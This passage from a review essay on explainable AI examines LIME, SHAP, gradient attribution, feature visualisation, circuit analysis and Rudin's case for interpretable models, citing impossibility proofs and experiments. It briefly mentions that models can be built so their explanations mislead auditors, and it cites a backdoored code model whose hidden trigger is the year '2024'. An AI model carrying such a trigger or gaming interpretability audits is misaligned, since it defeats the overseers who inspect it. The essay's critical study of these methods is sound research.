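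Critics may object that combining explanations also combines their errors. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that assigned brain scan protocols. Researchers used integrated gradients to find the words behind its decisions, and removing those words sharply reduced the model's performance, which seemed to confirm the explanation. But experts found that the highlighted words often didn't include the clinically decisive ones. The model may have been using the wrong words, the attribution may have been misleading, or the removal test may have been too weak to reveal other important words. A feature visualisation would add another possible error, and if the picture and the heat map seemed to agree, people might trust both more than they should.

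Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so answering a different question would not excuse failing a test. Combining two methods would then earn more trust only if people given both explanations predicted the model's behaviour better, or found more of its faults, than people given one. Agreement between methods also counts for less if both could fail for the same reason. LIME and feature visualisation use different information, but both can rely on inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

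### Opaque models should give way to understandable ones

Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions, whether or not the method looks inside the model. Her central argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model, and one that doesn't reproduce everything must be inaccurate for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has no firm grounds for trusting it in any of them.

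She also argues that even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful. For one photograph of a dog, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. They showed which part of the image the network used, but not how it used it. Heat maps often come from gradients or activations, so looking inside the network doesn't solve this problem by itself.

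Her alternative is a model that people can read directly. An algorithm called CORELS produced one for the same task as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Shorter inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of 130-entry forms would contain at least one.

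Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the task. She accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build and are harder for companies to profit from, and that applying the ban too broadly could discourage useful work by industry.

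Afroogh and colleagues turn the argument about faithfulness into a paradox. If a surrogate matches the original model completely, the original was already understandable and needed no surrogate. If it doesn't match, another model has to explain how the two are related, and so on without end. The second half is weak, because it may be enough to measure a mismatch without explaining it. For example, LIME's users can check how closely the surrogate predicts the model's outputs near an input.

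Rudin also treats incomplete explanations as wrong ones. "Raising x₁ never lowers the output" is true of network A for all inputs, although it couldn't replace the network. The 90% argument applies to a surrogate used as a full substitute for the model. It applies less directly to a narrow claim that people can check, or to a feature visualisation, which isn't meant to reproduce a model's outputs. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the network's reliance on the word "portable", so she concedes that such explanations can help find faults, even if they don't justify individual decisions.

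Afroogh and colleagues disagree with her about what should replace post-hoc explanations. They would often keep the opaque model and have experts in the field verify its outputs. They compare this to prescribing acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors do based on clinical trials although the drug's mechanism is not fully understood. They would also let developers keep studying models' internals and using tools such as LIME and SHAP for debugging, as long as nobody presents the results to users as reasons for a decision. In practice this position closely resembles the output-based view, since it makes observed behaviour the basis for relying on a model. It is also open to the objection that tests can miss what a model does on other inputs.

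The main difficulty for Rudin's proposal is that an understandable model that is equally accurate may not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no short set of rules could accurately judge a sentence's sentiment, because the vocabulary is too large and words interact. They argue that images and audio raise the same problem. Rudin replies that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. However, her most detailed examples use tables with meaningful columns. Barez and colleagues describe training methods that force neural networks to be sparse or modular, which makes their internals easier to read. These methods reduce accuracy, though larger models may recover it.

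Oh replies to Rudin differently, arguing that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so scientists who accept imperfect models should accept imperfect explanations too. The comparison is partly fair, but a post-hoc explanation adds a second source of error. A surrogate for COMPAS can be wrong about COMPAS as well as about the defendant. CORELS may also be wrong about who will be arrested, but the rules it shows are exactly the ones it applies.

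### Where the views part

The views differ most on what an explanation lets someone infer. Supporters of output-based explanation want conclusions about how a model behaves on inputs like those they have tried. Those who want to explain the mechanism hope for conclusions that also hold on untested inputs. Rudin doubts that anyone can safely base a high-stakes decision on either. Part of this dispute is mathematical, because one can prove what a given kind of explanation does or doesn't guarantee.

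They also disagree about whether the inputs each method uses to probe a model are realistic enough. LIME greys out patches of a photograph, Kernel SHAP can combine one person's age with another's criminal record, and feature visualisation generates artificial images. If a model treats such inputs differently from ordinary ones, access to its hidden units may add detail to the explanation without making it more relevant. A rule list such as CORELS avoids this problem because people can read its rules directly.

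The third disagreement is about whether explanations help users predict a model's behaviour or find its faults. Experiments can address this directly. If outputs are enough, LIME or SHAP scores should help people, and pictures of hidden units should add little. If mechanisms matter, people who can see inside the model should do better, especially on unusual inputs. If the methods are complementary, people with both kinds of explanation should do best. Critics of post-hoc explanation would expect small gains at most, and sometimes more confidence in a model that is wrong.

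## What each kind of explanation can and cannot guarantee

People usually want to infer more from an explanation than it states, such as whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision. A proof can establish which inferences are safe for every model of a given kind. Few inferences from attribution scores or feature visualisations are safe unless the user already knows something about the model. Descriptions of a network's mechanism use far more information, but many conflicting descriptions can fit the same network.

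### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attribution scores show how a model's output responds when one input feature changes a little. Two practical tasks depend on knowing this. In what researchers call recourse, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the result. An auditor wants to know whether the output depends at all on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

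Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties:

- Completeness, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms: the scores add up to the model's output for the input, minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a test that chooses between two hypotheses, such as "more income raises the output" and "more income lowers it". The test's specificity is its chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when the second is true. Each is measured on the model where the test does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test that uses only the scores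 has a specificity of at most 1 minus its sensitivity. A weighted coin that lands on "lowers" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%, so no test based only on the scores has a better guarantee than the coin.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal how the output responds. The theorem covers SHAP with independent sampling. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional sampling but have not proved one.

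### A counterexample with one input feature

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant's income is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(0.5) − f(0). Two possible models are:

- P(x) = 0.5 − 0.25 ReLU(x) + 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.4)
- Q(x) = 1 − P(x)

| Income | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.5 (applicant) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
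| Output of P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output of Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Income gets a score of 0 in both models, yet a small rise in income helps the applicant under P and does equal harm under Q. The score can also change when the model's behaviour near the applicant does not. If P's output at the baseline were 0.2 and its line still reached 0.4 at an income of 0.4, the score would be 0.3. The general proof shows that models with any two behaviours near the input can share any score, because each model can be adjusted far from the input until its average over the baseline gives that score. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because adding a function of the other features leaves the score for income unchanged.

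P and Q each have two hidden units, but methods that pass through those units do no better, because completeness forces integrated gradients and Deep SHAP to report 0 for both networks. The gradient at 0.5 separates them, since it is 1 for P and −1 for Q. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always correct about sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can query the model can estimate that gradient from outputs alone, so the problem here is what the methods report, not a lack of access to the hidden units.

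LIME is not both complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it can still fail in the same way. A version of LIME that switches income off by setting it to 0 would use only the outputs at 0.5 and 0. In each model, these two outputs are equal, so income would get a coefficient of 0 in both.

### Trained networks and direct queries

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined the average over a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and a baseline split equally between −0.9 and 0.9, for example, the score is 0.19a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens about 31% of the time.

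They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether each method's scores predicted how the network's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables but often failed. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

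Some of these results depend on the set-up. The image experiments scored single pixels, whereas LIME users normally score patches. The version of LIME tested added small random noise to the input instead of switching parts off, which makes it resemble an averaged gradient. Questions about small changes also favour methods that measure only the effects of small changes. SHAP's scores are correct as a comparison between an input and a baseline, but the experiments are evidence against a common way of interpreting them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. P and Q show why values near zero don't establish that.

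Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. Any such change must then affect at least a fifth of the range, because the feature has to move by at least 0.01 for the output to move by 0.01. Eleven random queries would have a more than 91% chance of detecting it. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries detect a change of this size more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. That is still fewer than the 50,000 combinations of parts and baselines they used for each set of Kernel SHAP scores in their experiments on tabular data. However, a direct test checks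 only the behaviour it was designed for, so the auditor has to know what to test.

### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues proved a similar result for feature visualisation. They considered an idealised version that always finds the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and reports both activations. They then asked whether someone with this information could predict the unit's activation for a new input.

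A person who guesses halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no way of reading the visualisations guarantees a smaller error if the unit could be any function, any neural network, any piecewise linear function or any monotonic function. In these cases, the visualisations don't even guarantee that a person can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

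The proof constructs two functions with the same extremes. Take two units with one input between 0 and 1:

- U(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), which stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1
- V(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), which climbs to 1 by the time x reaches 0.5 and then stays there

Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they can receive identical visualisations. At x = 0.5, U is 0 and V is 1. Any single prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Tilting the flat stretches slightly would make each minimum and maximum unique and barely alter the values at 0.5.)

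Knowing that the unit is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, helps little, because Geirhos and colleagues prove that errors of at least a quarter of the range remain possible. For example, the function x and the unit U are both convex and have the same extremes, but they differ by 0.5 at the midpoint, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. Steeper units can make the error larger. ReLU(10x − 9) is also convex with the same extremes, but it differs from the function x by 0.9 at x = 0.9, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the two.

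Geirhos and colleagues found only a few exceptions. If the unit is constant, its minimum and maximum are equal and determine it completely. If the unit is an affine function of one input (a straight line), two points determine it. With two inputs, even an affine unit can be ambiguous. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0. They note that adding a penalty to the search could remove this ambiguity. A penalty on large inputs, for instance, moves the picture for 1 − x₂ to (0, 0) and leaves the picture for x₁ at (1, 0).

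A partial exception is a unit with a known limit on its steepness, called a Lipschitz constant. A limit of 1 per unit of input would rule out both U and V, leaving the straight line as the only possible function from 0 to 1. A limit of 2 or more would allow both. Image networks can be very steep, since the nearly invisible change to a picture of a school bus makes a network label it "ostrich", so a small enough limit is unlikely to hold unless the designers built it in.

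The difficulty remains with real images, because two units can have the same ten most activating photographs and still respond differently to others, even ones quite similar to those ten.

### Hidden units and assumptions about the model

The theorems show that both kinds of explanation leave out information the user wants, which is a stronger result than showing that a short summary is incomplete. Attribution scores leave out how the model behaves around the input being explained, where a user would most expect the scores to apply. Feature visualisation leaves out how a unit responds to inputs that don't drive it to its extremes, and nearly all ordinary inputs are of this kind.

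Neither proof requires the function to be a network's final output. U and V could be hidden units, and so could P and Q, in which case SHAP scores for their activations would still be 0. A picture of a unit may consist of many thousands of numbers, but together they specify only one input. The picture doesn't contain the weights of U, which would allow someone to calculate U's activation for any input.

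One objection is that training may rarely produce such functions. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is possible, but point out that their counterexamples are very simple, so training could easily learn them. Estimating how often it does would require a much better theory of training than anyone has. People can also predict a particular unit's behaviour correctly from its visualisations without contradicting the theorem, because some other unit would give the same visualisations but make those predictions wrong, and no one can tell from the pictures which of the two they have. For attribution, the experiments on eight datasets weaken the objection, because those networks came from ordinary training.

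Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the role of assumptions more precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with the set of models a user considers possible. Learning a prediction narrows this set, and learning the explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

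By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample by giving each point its own tiny region, and can use the remaining space to produce the required SHAP scores. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. Gradients are uninformative even when the model's steepness has a known limit, because the slope can be different immediately beside the point where it was measured. They become informative when the user also knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the gradient is right about sufficiently small changes, but without this second limit the user doesn't know how small the changes must be.

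The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations. The positive results are fairly weak, since an explanation counts as informative even if it constrains the model only in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues suggest pairing explanations with evidence about the model's robustness or simplicity. They consider the lack of guarantees less serious for debugging than for legal or safety decisions.

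*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete.

### Many mechanisms for one network

A description of a network's mechanism covers more than a maximum or a list of scores, but it may still have these problems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one such description meets the usual standards, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

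Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are subsets of the units and connections that produce the correct outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.
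- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they replaced the activations there with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Translating numbers into concepts is one source of ambiguity. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The interpretation of later units has to be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations but evidently leaves many.

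The median number of circuit interpretations increased from 38 to 910,000 when the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible descriptions of the same hidden units that all passed the same tests. Networks A and B illustrate a different problem, because we can tell those two networks apart by describing their hidden units. The exact formulas for a₁ and a₂ are still a unique account of how A's units calculate their activations. The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found arises when researchers simplify such formulas into concepts, which they have to do in any large network.

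The tests also depend on assumptions about how a network stores information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any function, however complicated, to translate activations into an algorithm's intermediate values, under mild conditions they can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task, and the match passed every replacement test even though the models couldn't do the task at all. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, but the definition of a match doesn't require linearity, and some networks appear to store some information nonlinearly. As training progressed, however, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so the method's results do partly reflect training.

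### Evidence from larger networks

These counts come from networks trained on logic gates, which may be unrepresentative. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They also trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the rest of the network, so they can conclude only that the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

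*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are also not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but that the different circuits were functionally interchangeable. The lack of a unique circuit is therefore less of a problem for learning what a circuit does than for learning where it is.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three language models on two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 hidden units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer to the final one, such as "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. For some of the questions where replacing all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no units in common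 could each change it alone. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which it only slightly preferred the right answer, and for 4 of the 13 on which its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between a slight and a stronger preference after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. The experiment is also weaker evidence of conflicting mechanisms than the XOR counts are, because two groups of units that can each change an answer may be parts of the same mechanism.

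Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that accepts several explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results. The comparison works only while the explanations agree. Two circuits that match on every tested input may differ on others, and an engineer who disables one circuit to remove a fault may find that the other still produces it.

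## Explanations built from inputs unlike real data

A model's users mostly care about the inputs it will receive in practice, but LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature visualisation take much of their evidence from off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on or receives in everyday use. These include greyed-out photographs, mixtures of two people's records and optimised images. For example, LIME can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad" by deleting words. A classifier trained on natural sentences may respond arbitrarily to this fragment, but LIME still fits its surrogate to the response.

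On a dataset that contains only (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), a network that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ gives the same results as one that outputs x₁ alone. Kernel SHAP with independent sampling still gives x₂ some credit in the first network and none in the second, entirely because it evaluates them at (0, 0.5), which is not in the data. Feature visualisation also produces an input outside the data, (1, 0), as its picture for the hidden unit a₁. On the real data, the unit's activation never exceeds half its peak. Both explanations are correct about the networks, but they describe behaviour that does not occur on this data.

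A model can be built so that its feature visualisations, or its LIME and SHAP explanations, are misleading while its behaviour on real data barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that auditors who did not train a model cannot rely on feature visualisations of it. Most developers do not want to deceive anyone, so it matters more whether ordinary training also produces models that handle synthetic inputs differently from real ones.

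### Comparing visualisations with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues looked for this gap in Inception V1. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so they knew what it should detect. If a picture made for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the activations in a layer for each of two images and compares the rankings. Each layer has three average similarities:

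- s₁, between photographs of the same class
- s₀, between photographs of different classes
- s, between visualisations and photographs of the same class

The layer's score is (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀). It is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble those photographs only as closely as photographs of other classes do. For example, if s₁ were 0.30, s₀ 0.20 and s 0.22, the score would be 0.2.

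Inception V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest holds 802,816 activations. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years, so they chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs the network misclassified and a few layers where s₁ and s₀ were almost equal.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations were barely more similar to photographs of their own class than to photographs of other classes. The similarity scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

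The scores stayed low even in layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. This is more concerning than low scores in the earliest layers, because a picture can have unusual edges and textures and still show the right object. The later rise in scores is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems, because gradient ascent directly increases the class unit's activation, and two images can produce similar activations in late layers after quite different processing in earlier ones.

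To test whether any unfamiliar dataset would do as badly, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which standard models are 10–15% less accurate, and with NINCO, whose classes do not appear in the network's training data. In both, photographs of the same class resembled one another much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, although synthetic images may be further from the training data than NINCO is.

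A visualisation can mislead even when it scores high, although a low score is still a warning. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would score high but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. The photographs that activate a unit most would also score high, because they are photographs.

The check is also less informative about hidden units, which have no known class of photographs for comparison. Its main results come from one network and one visualisation method. Photographs of a class often share backgrounds, so a picture that correctly leaves the background out could be somewhat less similar to them. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this well for the pictures they tested and gives good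 reason to doubt others. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Randomisation checks

The idea of a sanity check came from research on saliency maps, heat maps that score each pixel's importance to a prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map is useless for debugging if it stays the same when the model's weights change. They replaced trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

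Some popular methods did badly in the tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. These maps can still look convincing because they pick out the edges of the object in the photograph, as an edge detector would without using the model.

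Later work found that the result depends on both the method and the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods which leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, as did DeepLIFT and its SHAP version. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and models trained to label one and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the object that determined the label. When an image contains only one object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

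Researchers still test explanation methods by randomising a model's weights and checking whether the maps change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this test to a new image model and found that the maps changed considerably. A map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit their scores to the model's outputs, so randomising the weights will normally change their scores too, even when the altered inputs they rely on are unrealistic.

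### How often attribution methods disagree

A user might worry less about the inputs behind the scores if different methods gave the same scores. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared between methods, so they looked at which input features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores.

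Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also ranked in the same position. If LIME's top three are age, prior offences and race, and Kernel SHAP's are prior offences, age and race, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is one third.

One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has seven input features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On the news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On tabular data, the methods disagreed with each other to a similar or greater degree when explaining neural networks than when explaining logistic regression.

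On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave image patches similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is weak evidence that they are right, because both remove whole patches, and a network that reacts oddly to missing patches could distort both sets of scores in the same way.

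Disagreement between methods doesn't show that one has failed. For networks A and B on the input (1, 0.5), the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, while Kernel SHAP gives x₂ a quarter of the credit. Both results are correct because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as the baseline and the set of altered inputs, and consider it usually meaningless to ask which method is correct unless those choices are specified. *Order in the Court* (2021) earlier questioned whether agreement is a suitable test of explanations.

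The problem persists in recent work. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The study warns that averaging the two rankings produces one that neither method supports. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between LIME and two forms of SHAP as a practical sign of robustness, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. It notes that the methods may disagree where the model is strongly non-linear or has little data to support it, which is also where altered inputs are least reliable.

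Users have few good ways to resolve these conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses indicated that the participants relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### VITAL: matching the statistics of real images

One solution is to make the inputs more realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several hidden layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 real images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The real images are random photographs with the relevant label for a class, or the image patches that activate the unit most for a hidden unit.

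VITAL sorts each channel's activations in the synthetic image and compares them with sorted activations from real images. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 0, 5 and 1 in the synthetic image, and the sorted real activations are 0, 1 and 2. The synthetic activations sort to 0, 1 and 5, so the 5 gets a target of 2, and the mean squared difference is 9 / 3 = 3. Reducing this difference discourages the repeated patterns that earlier methods produce, because repetition creates too many high activations.

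For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies activations by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For example, a unit that responds to birds' beaks may often be active in photographs that contain grass. The relevance scores reduce the influence of channels that respond to the grass but don't contribute to the unit's activation.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether the pictures were recognisable using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For a ResNet50 classifier, CLIP identified the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 12.9% for MACO, 6.7% for the Fourier method and 69.1% for real photographs. For one vision transformer, it recognised VITAL's pictures slightly more often than real photographs. VITAL's pictures also scored much better than those of MACO and the Fourier method on a standard measure of realism, but the researchers acknowledge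 that this measure is close to what VITAL optimises.

The gains for hidden units were smaller. In a study in the supplement to *VITAL*, 42 participants answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL's pictures of hidden units, 88.9% with MACO's and 87.3% with the Fourier method's. The task followed an earlier protocol and resembled matching a visualisation to real images. This favours VITAL, which builds its pictures from the real images that activate the unit most.

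VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' check, since it directly reduces differences in hidden activations between synthetic and real images. For the same reason, a good result would be weak evidence that the picture shows what the unit responds to. VITAL's usual objective for classes doesn't include the class unit's activation. It matches the picture's hidden-layer statistics to those of photographs with the class label. If the class unit used only half of what those photographs have in common, the picture could still show all of it.

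### LIME-LLM: replacing words instead of deleting them

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to text. They choose which words to keep, and a language model replaces the rest with fluent alternatives. Half of the 20 altered copies are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction, and half to change it. For "The movie was bad", one copy might keep the first three words and end with "great". A linear surrogate then scores the original words, as in LIME.

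LIME-LLM keeps the selected words unchanged, whereas LLiMe, an earlier method, paraphrases freely. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so the surrogate can't separate their effects on the prediction.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 150 short texts that BERT-based classifiers had labelled correctly. They compared each method's scores with the words human annotators had marked as important. The table gives the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

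| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM beat integrated gradients on all three tasks without access to the classifier's internals. Integrated gradients did better on sentiment and toxic language under a second measure that puts more weight on precision. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results on grammar to broken sentences that carry no signal. That can't be the full explanation, because scores with no signal should be near 0.5, and LIME's was 0.255.

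More seriously, agreement with human annotators measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which an annotator would not have marked, so LIME would have scored worse on this test for finding the fault. Restricting the test to correct predictions makes such cases less likely to appear. Some of the improvement may also reflect the language model's own estimate of which words matter instead of the classifier's behaviour. Mihaila and colleagues tuned the language model's instructions on other texts with marked words, and had it give priority to replacing words that seemed important.

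### What realistic inputs can hide

Unrealistic inputs can also reveal network behaviour that a method restricted to realistic pictures would miss. For example, CaffeNet classifies certain patterns of noise as a bell pepper. This may not matter for a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs, but it matters a great deal if an attacker can choose the inputs or a faulty camera produces images unlike the training data.

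Replacing words with realistic alternatives can sometimes reveal more than deleting them. In Barez and colleagues' example of insecure code, a replacement could change "2023" to "2024" and expose the hidden trigger, which LIME's deletions would miss. But the language model that fills the gaps would have to choose that year, and it would be less likely to produce a trigger that looked like nonsense.

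VITAL's supplement describes a conflict between realism and faithfulness. For the mushroom class "agaric", the usual version shows a whole mushroom. Adding relevance scores leaves mainly the cap and the colour of its spores, which Görgün and colleagues take to be what the network uses. People recognise the whole mushroom more easily, but it includes parts, such as the stem, that apparently matter little to the classification.

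The choice of real images also affects the result. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The network still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class, so its predictions did not reveal that they had become less representative. Making a second picture without the realism constraint and comparing the unit's activation for both would show how much of the response the realistic picture leaves unexplained.

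## Tests on image classifiers: predicting behaviour and finding faults

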